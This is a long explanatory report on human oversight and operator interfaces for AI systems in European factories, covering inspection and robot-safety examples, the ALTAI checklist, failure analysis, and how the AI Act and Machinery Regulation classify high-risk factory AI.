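# Human Oversight and Operator Interfaces for AI in Factories

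## AI on the factory floor and the people who work with it

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) in factories means that people deliberately watch an AI system and can recognise a problem and intervene. Often this is done by the operator, the person who works at or with the machine, but it may be done by a shift leader or an engineer. What that person can see and do depends on the human–machine interface (HMI), meaning the screens, lights, sounds, buttons and other controls used to monitor and command the machine. European law sets requirements for both the oversight and the interface. Whether people can meet them depends a good deal on what the AI does and where its output goes.

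Most of the AI used in factories is machine learning, software that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by an engineer. Lee, Su and colleagues (2026), in *2026 Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Smart Manufacturing*, observe that inspection, maintenance and scheduling used to rely heavily on manual work and that algorithms can now handle them. How these tasks are divided between algorithms and people varies widely, but in most cases somebody still has to act on the algorithm's output.

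### Five uses

Visual inspection systems take a picture of a part and judge it, usually marking any suspicious spot. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* (Ünal, Okasha and colleagues, 2026) describes an inspection cell at the Silverline kitchen-appliance factory in Turkey. A robot arm moves a camera over the glass and metal surfaces of a cooker hood, and a detector marks regions that look defective. The marks appear over the picture on the operator's screen, with an audible alert, and the operator accepts or rejects the hood. At a Philips factory in the Netherlands, the software passed uncertain cases to a person and then learned from the answers, according to *People-first approach helps build trust in manufacturing AI*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research-results service. *Look*, a 2025 account of the research project WIRKsam, includes a case at an earlier stage, in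 which people check every metal filter mesh for cars by hand and an AI system is intended to make the work easier.

Predictive maintenance systems use measurements from a machine, such as vibration or motor current, to produce an alert or a forecast that a component is wearing out. A maintenance technician reads it and decides whether to open the machine now, at the weekend or not at all. The technician does not have to act within seconds and can often check the alert by inspecting the machine.

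A third group of systems uses readings from the process to recommend or set values such as a furnace temperature or the feed rate of a cutting tool. *Look* describes a metalworking case in which AI is meant to support the decision about which adjustments to make, so a person still makes them. Software can also write the new value directly into the machine's controller, and the operator then learns of the change from the screen, if at all.

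Robots need learned models to find their way and to notice people. The models take in camera or scanner data and output a path, a speed or a stop. At the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, developers trained robots in simulation to move safely around co-workers and gave them safety zones that change as the work goes on. CORDIS reports that no collisions occurred, but it does not give the number of hours or encounters, so the result is hard to assess. Here, the person closest to the model's output is also the person the system has to protect, and that person can do little more than step back or press a stop button.

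The fifth use, assigning or monitoring work, relies partly on data about the workers themselves. Scheduling software assigns tasks based on orders, machine states and staff, and monitoring software tracks how people carry them out. *AI-driven visual monitoring of industrial assembly tasks* (Nardon, Messelodi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses video from several angles to infer which assembly step a person is most likely performing. The system was tested on LEGO assemblies and on reconfiguring the moulds of a hydraulic press, and its stated aims were to prevent damage to equipment and keep workers safe. A shift leader would normally act on such output, and the same record could also show who is slow. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, classes only some of these five uses as high-risk and attaches detailed duties to those.

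### From sensor to screen

Factories had automatic control long before they had AI, and learned models are mostly added to existing control loops. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes how these loops work. A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller, typically a small industrial computer. The controller uses a control algorithm to turn the measurement and the set point, which is the value the process ought to have, into a command for an actuator, such as a valve, motor or switch. The actuator changes the process, the sensor measures again, and the loop repeats every few milliseconds or every few minutes, depending on the process.

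Operators and engineers use the HMI to follow the state of the process, look up its history, change set points and adjust the controller's parameters. The HMI sits beside this loop, which runs automatically without needing them to act. Some monitoring systems have no direct link between sensor and actuator. In these, the readings go to a station, where a person analyses them and takes any action needed.

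A learned model can enter the chain at several points. *Global Automation Atlas*, a 2026 classification of machines, distinguishes models that infer a state ("this part is defective", "a person is present") while control stays conventional, models that rank or recommend choices for a wider workflow, and models that replace the control algorithm by turning sensed states directly into control actions.

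This classification doesn't show whether a person stands between the model and the actuator, though, which is important to the operator. Silverline's detector infers a state, and a person decides what to do about it. In a test set-up in *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (2026), a camera likewise only recognises a piece of material, but its result goes to a controller, which leaves the operator no decision to make. The controller halts the conveyor for the inspection, attaches the result to a record of the piece, restarts the belt if the conditions allow it, and uses the result to direct a sorting robot.

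The engineers at Silverline also kept the emergency stop independent of the AI. A separate controller with its own safety network handles the stop buttons and monitors the robot's speed, so a person can halt all motion regardless of the detector's output.

### Camera A and Camera B

Two invented cameras, simple enough to carry through all the questions that follow, show how much depends on this wiring.

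Camera A hangs over a conveyor in a plant that makes stamped metal parts. It photographs each part, and a learned model scores the picture from 0 to 1 by how strongly it resembles the defective parts in the training data. When the score exceeds a threshold set by an engineer, the controller opens a gate and the part slides into a reject bin. Other parts go on to packing. The operator's screen shows the latest picture, the marked region and the score. The operator can stop the line, or take a part out of the bin, examine it and put it back on the belt. A defective part that passes is called an escape, and a good part that lands in the bin is called a false reject. Lowering the threshold reduces escapes but increases false rejects, and no threshold eliminates both unless the model separates good parts from defective ones perfectly.

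Camera B is mounted above a robot that works without a fence. Its model detects people in the image and estimates how far they are from the arm. The controller slows the robot when somebody enters an outer zone and stops it when they enter an inner zone. A lamp and a screen show the current state. After a stop, the operator restarts the robot with a button outside the zones. An emergency-stop button stops the robot through a circuit that does not depend on the camera. If the model misses a person, the robot continues at full speed beside someone who expects it to slow down. If the model mistakes a hanging cable for a person, production stops unnecessarily, and after many false stops somebody may look for a way to switch Camera B off.

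The two cases differ greatly in how much time the overseer has to act. Silverline's system takes about half a second from picture to display, which is fast enough for someone inspecting a cooker hood. In the same half second, a person walking at 1.6 metres a second covers 80 centimetres, and an operator watching a screen would still have to notice the danger and reach the button. NIST lists two design considerations that conflict here. Human oversight and control are essential in most safety-critical operations, but people may be unable to meet a process's timing requirements reliably, which makes automatic controllers necessary. Camera B's overseer can test beforehand whether the camera detects people and take the robot out of use if it does not, but usually could not catch a single missed detection in time.

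### Programmed logic and learned models

If a gauge did Camera A's work, its program might contain a line that opens the gate whenever a part measures more than 20.1 millimetres across. A technician could read that line, predict what would happen to a part of 20.2 millimetres and find out why a good part landed in the bin. Camera A's model contains no such line. Training adjusted a very large set of numbers until the outputs matched the labels on the example pictures, and all those numbers together produce the score. Lee and colleagues count this opacity among the main gaps between current AI and what factories need, because engineers find it hard to understand or fully trust the outputs. Anyone can read a short decision tree, which also comes from data, but the models that recognise defects and people in pictures are generally far too large to read in this way. A mark on the screen helps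 the operator look in the right place but does not explain why the score was high.

The errors also differ. A faulty programmed rule tends to fail in the same way every time, and correcting it removes the fault. A learned model has an error rate, and nobody can tell in advance which parts it will get wrong. If Camera A classifies 99 parts in 100 correctly, it will misclassify roughly 100 of every 10,000. A finished model normally gives the same score to the same picture, but no two parts produce quite the same picture.

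Silverline's defect detector reached an accuracy of about 85% against reference inspections. Most errors were false alarms on white hoods, where the lit icons on the control panel resembled defects. Ünal and colleagues considered this good enough for a pilot because the operator visually verifies every region that the detector flags. This check is a reasonable safeguard against false alarms but a weaker one against missed defects, because the operator has no prompt to look at an unflagged defect, and operators in the pilot looked at the component 82% less often than before.

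Finally, a learned model can fail on inputs unlike its training data, and the screen may show nothing unusual when it does. Lee and colleagues note that models trained on one machine, production line or factory often perform poorly on another. At Silverline, strong overhead lights cast reflections and shadows on the metal and glass, which made the detector perform worse. The team added lamps and moved others, fitted a polarising filter to the camera and retrained the model with pictures taken under the new light. They also had the software flag low-confidence predictions before these could become robot commands. This is a sensible precaution, but a model can also give a wrong prediction with high confidence when a picture is unlike any in its training data. For Camera A, such a picture might show an oilier batch of steel, and for Camera B, a person crouching under a dark coat. These errors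 are harder to predict than those of a dirty gauge, because a technician knows what a gauge measures and can work out how dirt will affect it.

### Product law, the manufacturer and the employer

Before a company may sell a machine in the EU, it has to show that the machine is safe. The procedure has three steps and follows a common framework for product laws. That framework dates from 2008, according to *European product act*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Ashton, 2026). The EU's new law for machines is the Machinery Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). It will apply from 20 January 2027 and replace a 2006 directive, according to a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency (EU-OSHA, *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*). Amendments in July 2026 changed parts of this regulation and the AI Act.

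The law sets only essential health and safety requirements and leaves most of the technical detail to standards, which are written by European standards organisations such as CEN. Once the EU's Official Journal has published a standard's reference, it counts as a harmonised standard, and the law presumes that a machine built to it meets the requirements it covers. Following a standard is voluntary, but CEN's *The 'New Approach'* points out that whoever affixes the CE marking without relying on a harmonised standard bears the burden of proving that the product conforms.

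In October 2026 the European Commission proposed to cut the average time for setting a standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). Even four years is long in machine learning. As a fallback, the Commission may issue its own "common specifications", which carry the same legal benefit as standards. Under the Machinery Regulation, it may do so only if the standards organisations have refused its request, missed the deadline or delivered something that does not meet the request, and if no suitable standard exists or is expected soon.

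In the third step, conformity assessment, the manufacturer demonstrates that the machine meets the requirements. For most machines the manufacturer does this internally, then signs a declaration of conformity and affixes the CE marking. The marking is therefore in most cases the manufacturer's own statement, not a certificate from an authority. Stricter procedures apply to machines on a special list. The manufacturer may still assess some of these itself, but only if it has followed harmonised standards or common specifications that cover all the relevant requirements, so a manufacturer that ignores the voluntary standards may lose this option. For six higher-risk categories, an independent body has to take part. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, a summary of the law as adopted in 2023, includes among them safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving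 behaviour using machine learning approaches". Camera B may belong there, though lawyers dispute whether those words cover a model that no longer learns in use. Camera A raises less of a problem under this law, because the requirements protect health and safety and so concern the moving gate much more than the verdict on the part.

The Machinery Regulation's provision on source code fits learned models awkwardly. Authorities may demand a machine's source code or programming logic where they need it to check compliance, and the regulation defines source code as software in a form that is "unambiguous and understandable to humans". That definition covers the program around Camera B's model but hardly fits the numbers inside the model.

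All these duties fall on the manufacturer and on others in the supply chain, such as importers. The employer chooses where the machine stands, who works at it, what training they get and how often someone cleans the lens. The AI Act makes a similar division between the provider, which puts an AI system on the market, and the deployer, which uses it and in a factory is normally the employer. The manufacturer and employer depend on each other, because a machine has to meet the essential requirements when it is "properly installed and maintained" and used as intended or in foreseeable ways. A manufacturer does not control conditions such as Silverline's ceiling lights. EU countries may also set their own rules to protect workers who use machines, as long as these do not lead to changes to the machines that conflict with the regulation.

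An employer can still count as a manufacturer under the law. This happens when a company builds a machine for its own use, as a plant with good engineers might do with Camera A, or when it makes a substantial physical or digital modification to a machine already in use. A modification is substantial only if the maker did not foresee it and it creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk so much that the machine needs, for instance, new protective devices that require changes to its safety controls. A factory that loads a new model into Camera B and lets the robot run faster would have to check whether it has made a substantial modification.

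## What human oversight means and what European ethics guidelines ask

An operator at Silverline accepts or rejects a cooker hood, a technician reads a vibration alert, and somebody restarts Camera B's robot after a stop. All three deal with the output of an AI system, but they do not necessarily oversee it. A definition from a 2025 seminar at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science meetings, helps to tell the difference. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. They are effective to the extent that they make harm less likely and less severe.

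### The parts of the definition

"Deliberate" means an organisation has assigned someone the job, trained them for it and included it in its structure. A packer who happens to notice bent parts coming past Camera A helps the plant, but nobody assigned the packer that task, and bent parts may get through on the next shift.

Several people often share the work of oversight, and each needs an explicit task. An operator may monitor individual outputs while a specialist reviews borderline cases, developers track the system's behaviour over months, and a compliance officer checks whether the operators and developers talk to each other.

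Monitoring means comparing what the system does with a benchmark such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. It fails if the relevant information never reaches the overseer, or if the overseer overlooks or misreads it. Suppose the lamp over Camera A grows dimmer and the share of rejected parts climbs from 2% to 5%. The operator can't see the trend if the screen shows only the latest part, and may overlook it if the share appears in small grey figures. An operator who does notice the rise may still blame a poor batch of steel.

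Intervention can mean stopping the system, but Gaube and colleagues also include correcting an output, flagging a case, passing a decision upwards, and retraining or redesigning the system. The overseer needs permission, skill and the willingness to act, and the action has to be feasible in the time and at the cost the situation allows. An operator will seldom correct a single wrong verdict if doing so means halting the whole line.

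Effective oversight can take three forms, each more demanding than the one before. In a handover, people take over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, they identify bad outputs and decide whether to override them. In synergy, they must override the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, so that people and system together do better than either would alone. An operator who returns both good and cracked parts from Camera A's bin to the belt may well do worse than the camera by itself.

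The definition does not require oversight to succeed. People who monitor a system badly still oversee it, so it always makes sense to ask whether a factory's oversight works. The definition also leaves open how much risk reduction is "sufficient". The answer will differ greatly between a system that might misjudge a bracket and one that might fail to detect a person, and it has to come from the law, standards or the employer's own risk assessment.

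### What oversight is not

Operating a machine and overseeing it are different roles, though one person can hold both. Gaube and colleagues separate a task layer, which contains the AI system, the people who work with it and the rules they work under, from an oversight layer that monitors it. An operator who loads the belt and clears jams under Camera A works in the task layer, but moves into the oversight layer when he or she checks the camera's verdicts against the parts and corrects any that are wrong.

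Human agency is a person's ability to make their own informed decisions. The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) place agency and oversight under the same heading, but one can exist without the other. For example, a shift leader may oversee scheduling software well while the workers it schedules have no say in their shifts.

Explainability, the ability to explain why a system produced an output, can help an overseer interpret what the screen shows. Gaube and colleagues consider it a possible prerequisite for effective oversight but warn that explanations guarantee neither understanding nor reliable intervention. Even excellent explanations provide no oversight if nobody watches the screen. An operator can also catch a false reject by checking the part with a gauge, without knowing why its score was high.

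An automatic safety function prevents or reduces risk to people or property without waiting for anyone to decide. When Camera B stops the robot, that is not human oversight, even if the stop protects people better than any overseer could. People oversee Camera B mainly by testing it beforehand. An emergency-stop button combines human oversight with an automatic function, because a person decides to stop the machine and a circuit carries out the decision. Gaube and colleagues regard human oversight as one layer of risk management because it cannot deal with every risk. Even an attentive operator therefore cannot adequately replace an automatic stop.

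### Six hundred rejects an hour

Suppose the plant changes Camera A so that an operator has to confirm every reject on the screen before the part goes to scrap. If there are 600 rejects in an hour, the operator has six seconds for each. Formally, this is oversight, because the plant has assigned the job, the operator sees every picture, and a second button returns the part to the belt.

The operator's check is useful if 30 of the 600 parts are good and the operator finds 20 of them. An operator who presses "confirm" 600 times produces the same result as the camera alone, except that a person now appears to be responsible for it. Gaube and colleagues warn of this illusion of control, in which people carry the responsibility without the means to prevent harm. They also say that productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance undermine oversight. A plant that expects 600 confirmations an hour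 has set such a target, even if unintentionally.

A more basic problem is that, as at Silverline, nothing prompts the operator to look for escapes. Even flawless work at the screen does nothing to reduce the risk of a cracked bracket ending up in a customer's car. The operator may be overseeing Camera A with respect to wasted parts but not dangerous ones. An employer who describes the job as "human oversight" ought to say which risk it is meant to reduce.

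An engineer who reads Camera A's logs once a week may fit the definition better, despite being much further from the belt. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, which corrects single outputs before they do harm, from systemic oversight, in which people study aggregated data and recalibrate, retrain or redesign the system. The engineer might find that rejects rise every afternoon when sunlight reaches the belt, which is hard to notice when looking at only six seconds at a time.

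The weekly review may come too late, because parts made since the last one may already have left the factory. The scores and verdicts in the log do not show whether a passed part was sound, so the engineer will not learn about defective parts that passed unless somebody measures a sample of passed parts or a customer complains. An engineer who writes a report but cannot change the threshold or get anyone else to change it can monitor the system but not intervene. With Camera B, a weekly review could not prevent Tuesday's missed detection, but it might show that operators had pressed the emergency stop five times near the same corner.

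Gaube and colleagues add a layer of compliance oversight, in which somebody enforces legal and contractual duties. In the plant, this might be a quality manager who makes sure the weekly review happens and can order the model to be retrained. People can also pass problems from one layer to another. An operator who suspects the lamp is at fault cannot retrain the model but can alert the engineer the same day, if the plant has told both of them how to do this.

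### In the loop, on the loop and in command

The best-known European vocabulary for oversight comes from the Ethics Guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which are older than the Dagstuhl definition. The European Commission set up this independent group in June 2018, and the group presented its guidelines on 8 April 2019, after a draft had drawn more than 500 comments. According to the guidelines, trustworthy AI should be lawful, ethical and robust, and it should meet seven requirements. Two of these, "human agency and oversight" and "technical robustness and safety", matter most to machine operators. The others concern privacy and data, transparency, fairness, the well-being of society and the environment, and accountability. The guidelines are voluntary, but Article 14 of the AI Act now makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems.

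The guidelines name three modes of oversight, which the group also defines in its checklist of 2020, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)*:

- **Human-in-the-loop:** people can intervene in every decision cycle of the system.
- **Human-on-the-loop:** people can intervene while the system is being designed, and they monitor its operation.
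- **Human-in-command:** people can oversee the system's overall activity, including its wider economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and can decide when and how to use it. They may decide not to use it at all, or to keep the ability to override its decisions.

All three definitions describe a capability, which a person can have without using, so the operator with 600 rejects an hour counts as in the loop. The definition of human-on-the-loop is narrower than common usage. Engineers often use the phrase for a supervisor who watches a running system and can step in at any moment, but the expert group mentions intervention only during the design cycle, followed by monitoring.

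For visual inspection, the right mode of oversight depends mostly on speed. A person can be in the loop for cooker hoods, because each hood stays in place while the operator looks at the marked regions. Camera A's parts come too fast for a person to check each one. People on the loop can instead set the threshold and watch the reject rate, and the plant can have a person decide only on parts that score near the threshold, much as Philips sent uncertain cases to a person.

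Having a human in the loop suits predictive maintenance better than any of the other uses, because the technician has time to check each alert. Checking every one takes little effort as long as false alerts stay rare.

Oversight in process control can be in the loop or on the loop. If the software recommends a furnace temperature, the operator who accepts or refuses it is in the loop. If the software writes a new value into the controller every few seconds, nobody can judge each one, so oversight has to be on the loop, with engineers setting the permitted range in advance and operators monitoring the trend.

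Robots that work near people also need humans on the loop. Camera B makes decisions too quickly for anyone to approve them, so the interventions that matter happen during design and testing, with the emergency stop as a last resort. Somebody in command still has to decide whether the robot should run without a fence.

Software that assigns or monitors work primarily needs humans in command, because its effects fall largely on people who do not use it, and an overseer reviewing one output at a time cannot settle whether the plant should record how fast each person works. When the software's output could lead to a decision about an individual, such as a warning for slow work, a person should also be in the loop. This combination is consistent with ALTAI, which lets assessors choose as many oversight modes as apply.

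### The questions in ALTAI

The guidelines came with a first version of the assessment list, which companies and other organisations tried out between June and December 2019. The expert group held fifty in-depth interviews during this pilot phase and published the final list in July 2020 as a document and a web tool. The list recommends that a mixed team fill it in, including the front-line staff who will use the system.

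On oversight, the team first chooses the modes that apply. It then states whether the overseers have had "specific training on how to exercise oversight", whether anyone has set up ways to detect and respond to undesirable effects, whether there is a "'stop button' or procedure to safely abort an operation", and whether self-learning or autonomous systems have extra controls. On human agency, the High-Level Expert Group on AI asks about procedures against over-reliance, which psychologists study as automation bias.

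The questions on technical robustness are more numerous, and some are directly useful in a factory. One is whether the training data represent the environment in which the system will work. Silverline's engineers would have had to check their ceiling lights to answer it. Others are whether somebody monitors and documents the system's accuracy and tells users what accuracy to expect. According to a note, accuracy may be the wrong measure. If one part in a hundred were defective and Camera A passed every part, it would be right 99% of the time but catch no defects.

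The team also has to say whether there are "tested failsafe fallback plans" and a procedure for results with low confidence. For Camera A, such a plan might be to send all parts to manual inspection when the camera fails. For Camera B, it would have to include bringing the robot to a safe stop. The team also answers security questions about manipulated training data, inputs made to mislead the model, and whether anyone has tested the system by trying to attack it.

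Outside these two requirements, other questions concern work itself: whether the organisation informed and consulted workers and their representatives in advance, whether workers understand what the system can and cannot do, and whether they might lose skills. These questions also matter for oversight, because an inspector who no longer examines parts may gradually lose the ability to tell when the camera is wrong.

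### Two adaptations to manufacturing

OPTIMAI, an EU-funded research project on industrial AI, produced a short adaptation of the guidelines. In *GConsumers and Audiovisual Platforms*, which is about factory AI despite its title, Guillen and Teodoro (2022) discuss the four ethical principles behind the seven requirements: human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. They argue that meaningful human control depends on building suitable human–machine interfaces into the technology. Operators also need expertise, competence and authority, and their training should cover the system's limits and automation bias.

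The word "authority" adds to ALTAI, whose oversight questions cover training but not whether the overseer may act on it. An operator who has learned to recognise Camera A's errors has the competence, but lacks full authority if they have to justify every line stop to a superior.

Guillen and Teodoro also stress that the expert group counts workers as vulnerable people, because employers hold more power and more information. They therefore argue for involving workers when the technology is developed and introduced. They want particularly high accuracy where an error could injure an operator, continuous monitoring of that accuracy and, if a system does cause harm, an explanation in plain language. They also warn that factory AI can become a means of surveillance. These principles give designers a general direction and require "appropriate" interfaces, but they don't specify what Camera A's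 screen should show or how long a picture should stay on it.

Researchers in another EU project, ASSISTANT, worked with industrial partners to build the guidelines' requirements into failure mode and effects analysis, a method that many factories already use. Engineers list the ways something can fail and score each from 1 to 10 for likelihood, severity and difficulty of detection. They multiply the three scores to get a risk number between 1 and 1,000. The project's list has more than 130 possible failures, grouped into families such as robustness, transparency, and human agency and oversight.

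Their worked example is a component that detects human bodies and predicts a worker's next task, which makes it a relative of Camera B. One entry is a robustness failure labelled "disruptive traits". The team gave it 2 for likelihood, 5 for severity and 5 for difficulty of detection:

2 × 5 × 5 = 50

The other entries ranged from 25 to 200. The team averaged the numbers within each family and added the averages: 57.5 for robustness, 150 for transparency and 50 for safety. The total of 257.5 was within the range the project had set as tolerable for a component of limited risk, so the team changed nothing. The team based the scores on expert judgement because the component was at an early stage and had no failure records.

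The method makes people name a particular failure and includes oversight in the risk calculation. If Camera B's operator tested every morning whether the camera recognised a person in a dark coat, the difficulty of detection might fall from 5 to 2 and the risk number from 50 to 20. But multiplying the scores can mislead. A failure that could kill someone, with a severity of 10, a likelihood of 1 and a difficulty of detection of 4, scores only 40, less than Camera B's original 50. Averaging also hides high numbers, as it did when the 200 was included in a family average of 150.

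The example is also weakest on human oversight. The team classed the component's interaction with the robot as high-risk and required an analysis of human oversight for it, but the published calculation covers only the component's perception function, which the team had classed as limited risk. Separating the two functions is hard to defend for a robot without a fence, because a collision may well happen when the camera fails to detect a person.

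### Are the checklists too general?

Designers can fairly complain that such lists don't help them design anything. The owners of Camera A and Camera B can both answer "yes" to the question about a stop button, but an engineer can't learn from that answer where to put the button, how quickly it must stop the system, or that stopping matters far more for one camera than for the other. The ASSISTANT researchers considered ALTAI an oversimplification that gave no insight into imminent failures, although they kept it as an extra step to catch considerations their own method had missed. Guillen and Teodoro also concede that their principles need finer detail and separate work on technologies such as collaborative robots.

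One project shows that general requirements can lead to specific features. In *Trustworthy-by-Design Generative AI Assistants for Industrial Troubleshooting*, Jadhav, Papadakis and Baryannis describe an assistant for a manufacturer of made-to-order products. The company's technical knowledge was scattered across manuals, diagrams, letters and the memories of experienced staff. The researchers chose three of ALTAI's seven requirements and asked what could go wrong under each.

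For robustness, Jadhav and colleagues guarded against unsupported advice by having the assistant draw on a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts about components, symptoms and procedures. For transparency, the records keep their sources, which helps users distinguish documented facts from the assistant's assumptions. For oversight, experts inspect the facts that a language model has extracted from the documents, and they correct, reject or flag doubtful ones before anything enters the database. This review takes place when people have time to exercise judgement.

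This is good evidence that the requirements can guide design, but the ALTAI checklist supplied only the headings. The designers worked out the failures and remedies from their knowledge of the factory's documents, and they left privacy and accountability for later. This is an early case study, and it is stronger evidence that such features are possible than that they prevent bad repairs.

ALTAI did much worse as a scoring tool in a 2026 study from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. In *Assessment of Trustworthiness of an Industrial AI System using ALTAI*, Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud examined the product recommender of an online marketplace for second-hand goods, not a factory system. The three researchers, with backgrounds in human–computer interaction, machine learning and data protection, first practised on the oversight questions and compared notes. Each then completed the whole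 assessment alone, and two senior employees of the marketplace completed a fourth one together.

The results differed widely. On transparency, one researcher's answers scored zero, the other two researchers' about 3, and the employees' about 4. The four sets of answers were closest on technical robustness, where all scored low. The assessors often lacked the facts, because the marketplace had bought the recommender ready-made and even the marketplace's technical lead could not answer several questions about how it worked. The web tool has no "don't know" option, so they had to guess. They also found the advice to provide a stop button hard to apply to an online shop. The employees said the exercise was of very little use for judging the recommender's quality.

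Tokas and colleagues cannot say how much of the disagreement came from missing information, how much from vague questions and how much from different values. They do not claim that the scores would carry over to other fields. A factory might do better in some respects, since people already know what a stop button means for a robot. But a plant that buys Camera B from a supplier may know as little about the training data as the marketplace did, and its answers on robustness would then also be guesses.

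Defenders of checklists usually say that they exist to start a discussion and should not be treated as measuring instruments. Similarly, the expert group presented ALTAI in 2020 as a tool for self-evaluation and reflection, and did not guarantee that a system assessed with it would meet the seven requirements. Tokas and colleagues likewise recommend that a mixed team work through the questions together, record its assumptions and treat disagreement as a sign that something is unclear or unknown. If an engineer rates Camera A's fallback plan highly and the night-shift operator has never heard of it, the difference between their answers is more useful than an average of the two.

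The defence is sound, but if the scores do not measure anything, a manufacturer or employer cannot use a good score as evidence that oversight works. That evidence has to come from tests with real parts, real operators and known errors.

Discussion can still reveal faults that a software test would miss. Gaube and colleagues turned their definition into a template for recording who monitors what, who decides and who may intervene. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. The hiring case revealed that two people were formally responsible for oversight and that each might leave it to the other. A plant could easily have the same problem with Camera A if the shift leader and the quality engineer each assume that the other is watching the reject rate.

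## Which factory AI the European high-risk rules cover

A company can use ALTAI for any AI system, but the AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk ones. Manufacturers and employers therefore first have to find out which systems are high-risk. The AI Act and the Machinery Regulation set the rules for this, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed both in July 2026.

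The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain, with practical examples, how the Commission interprets the rules. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the public could comment until 23 July, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026. Even the final version will not be binding, and the Commission notes in the part on general principles that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively. The May draft predates the July amendments, but the legislators adopted nearly the same definition of a safety function, and most of the draft's examples still hold.

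### Two routes into the high-risk class

The first route, in Article 6(1) of the AI Act, runs through product law. An AI system is high-risk if it meets two conditions:

1. It is intended as a safety component of a product, or is itself a product, under one of the laws listed in the Act's Annex I. These include the laws on machinery, lifts and pressure equipment.
2. The relevant law requires a third-party conformity assessment of that product, meaning that somebody other than the manufacturer checks it.

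The European Commission treats AI the same way whether it comes inside the machine or a supplier delivers it later as a software update, an add-on or a remote service. A person-detection program sold on its own can itself be a product, because the Machinery Regulation treats some software as a safety component.

The second route, in Article 6(2), depends on what the system is for. Annex III of the Act lists uses in areas such as education, biometrics and employment, and a system intended for one of them is high-risk whether or not it is part of a machine. For factories, the most important entry is point 4(b), on managing workers. As the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) set out, it covers systems intended to:

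- make decisions affecting the terms of a working relationship, promotion or dismissal,
- allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics, or
- monitor and evaluate people's performance and behaviour at work.

The July amendments left this wording alone. They did change the definition on which the product route depends.

### What counts as a safety component

Under the amended Article 3(14), a component of a product or AI system is a safety component if it meets either of two tests. It meets the first if it fulfils a safety function, which means that its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property. It meets the second if its failure or malfunction endangers people or property.

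The provider decides a system's intended purpose and states it in the instructions, technical documentation and sales material, so it has a good deal of control over the purpose limb. It has less control over the failure limb, where the European Commission looks at how the system is built and how it can go wrong. If a supplier advertised Camera B as a tool for smoother production and never mentioned injuries, the camera would still be a safety component, because the robot would hit somebody if the camera failed.

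The Commission's examples of safety functions include detecting dangerous situations, preventing a machine from starting, triggering a safe stop and supervising another safety system. They also include detecting wear in parts whose failure could hurt someone, so some predictive maintenance models may have a safety function. A model that monitors a hoist's brakes may well have one, but a model that forecasts wear in an ordinary conveyor bearing does not.

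The Commission counts false alarms, missed detections, drift and late outputs as malfunctions under the failure part of the test. The danger must be more than theoretical. A purely financial loss is not enough, so Camera A would not become a safety component by rejecting thousands of good brackets.

The legislators explained the new definition in recital 7 of the amending regulation. Recitals, the introductory paragraphs of an EU law, guide its interpretation but are not rules. The legislators considered the old definition so unclear that it could make too many systems high-risk. They therefore stated that a system has no safety function if its provider intends it solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation, convenience or aspects of quality control unrelated to safety. They also stated that being part of a regulated product does not by itself give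 a system a safety function.

Recital 7 deals only with the purpose part of the test. The binding rules are in two new paragraphs of Article 6. Paragraph 1a excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of the functions just listed. Paragraph 1b overrides that exclusion for any system whose failure "would endanger health and safety", so a system described as an optimiser can still be high-risk.

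The two paragraphs leave unclear whether a system that endangers only property is a safety component. The part of the definition about failure mentions property, but paragraph 1b does not. Suppose an optimiser could wreck a press but could not hurt anyone, because nobody can get near the press while it runs. The optimiser would be a safety component under the definition alone, but paragraph 1a seems to exclude it, and paragraph 1b does not clearly bring it back. The most natural reading is that it remains excluded.

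### Outside assessment and "self-evolving behaviour"

A safety component is high-risk only if the second condition also holds, and for machines this depends on Annex I of the Machinery Regulation. Part A lists the six categories that always need assessment by an independent "notified body". Part B lists 19 categories, including band saws, manually loaded metal presses and "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons", which manufacturers may still assess themselves if they follow the relevant standards.

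The European Commission counts products in both Part A and Part B as meeting the second condition. A manufacturer might argue that Part B products never do, because only Part A makes outside assessment unavoidable. In the Commission's view, however, using the standards-based option changes the assessment procedure but not the product's risk class. Recital 20 of the July amendments supports this reading. In it, the legislators explain that the maker of a product containing a high-risk AI system may still rely on harmonised standards where the product law allows it. That would make little sense if a system were high-risk only when a notified body had to be involved.

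Two of the six categories in Part A concern machine learning, and both apply only to systems with self-evolving behaviour that ensure safety functions. One covers safety components sold separately, and the other covers machines with such systems built in. The regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour", which can be read in two ways.

On the narrow reading, the phrase covers only models that keep learning while the machine is in use. On the broad reading, it covers any trained model, including one whose parameters no longer change after the sale. Most models in use are frozen in this way. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues for the broad reading because it believes the risk comes from behaviour that a system has learned instead of following programmed rules, and a frozen network still has to respond to inputs that nobody anticipated. Intertek says many technologists would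 first assume the narrow reading, but doesn't attribute that reading to any particular person or organisation. It also cites unnamed "expert interpretations" in support of its own view. Intertek sells conformity services for this regulation, so it stands to gain if more products need outside assessment.

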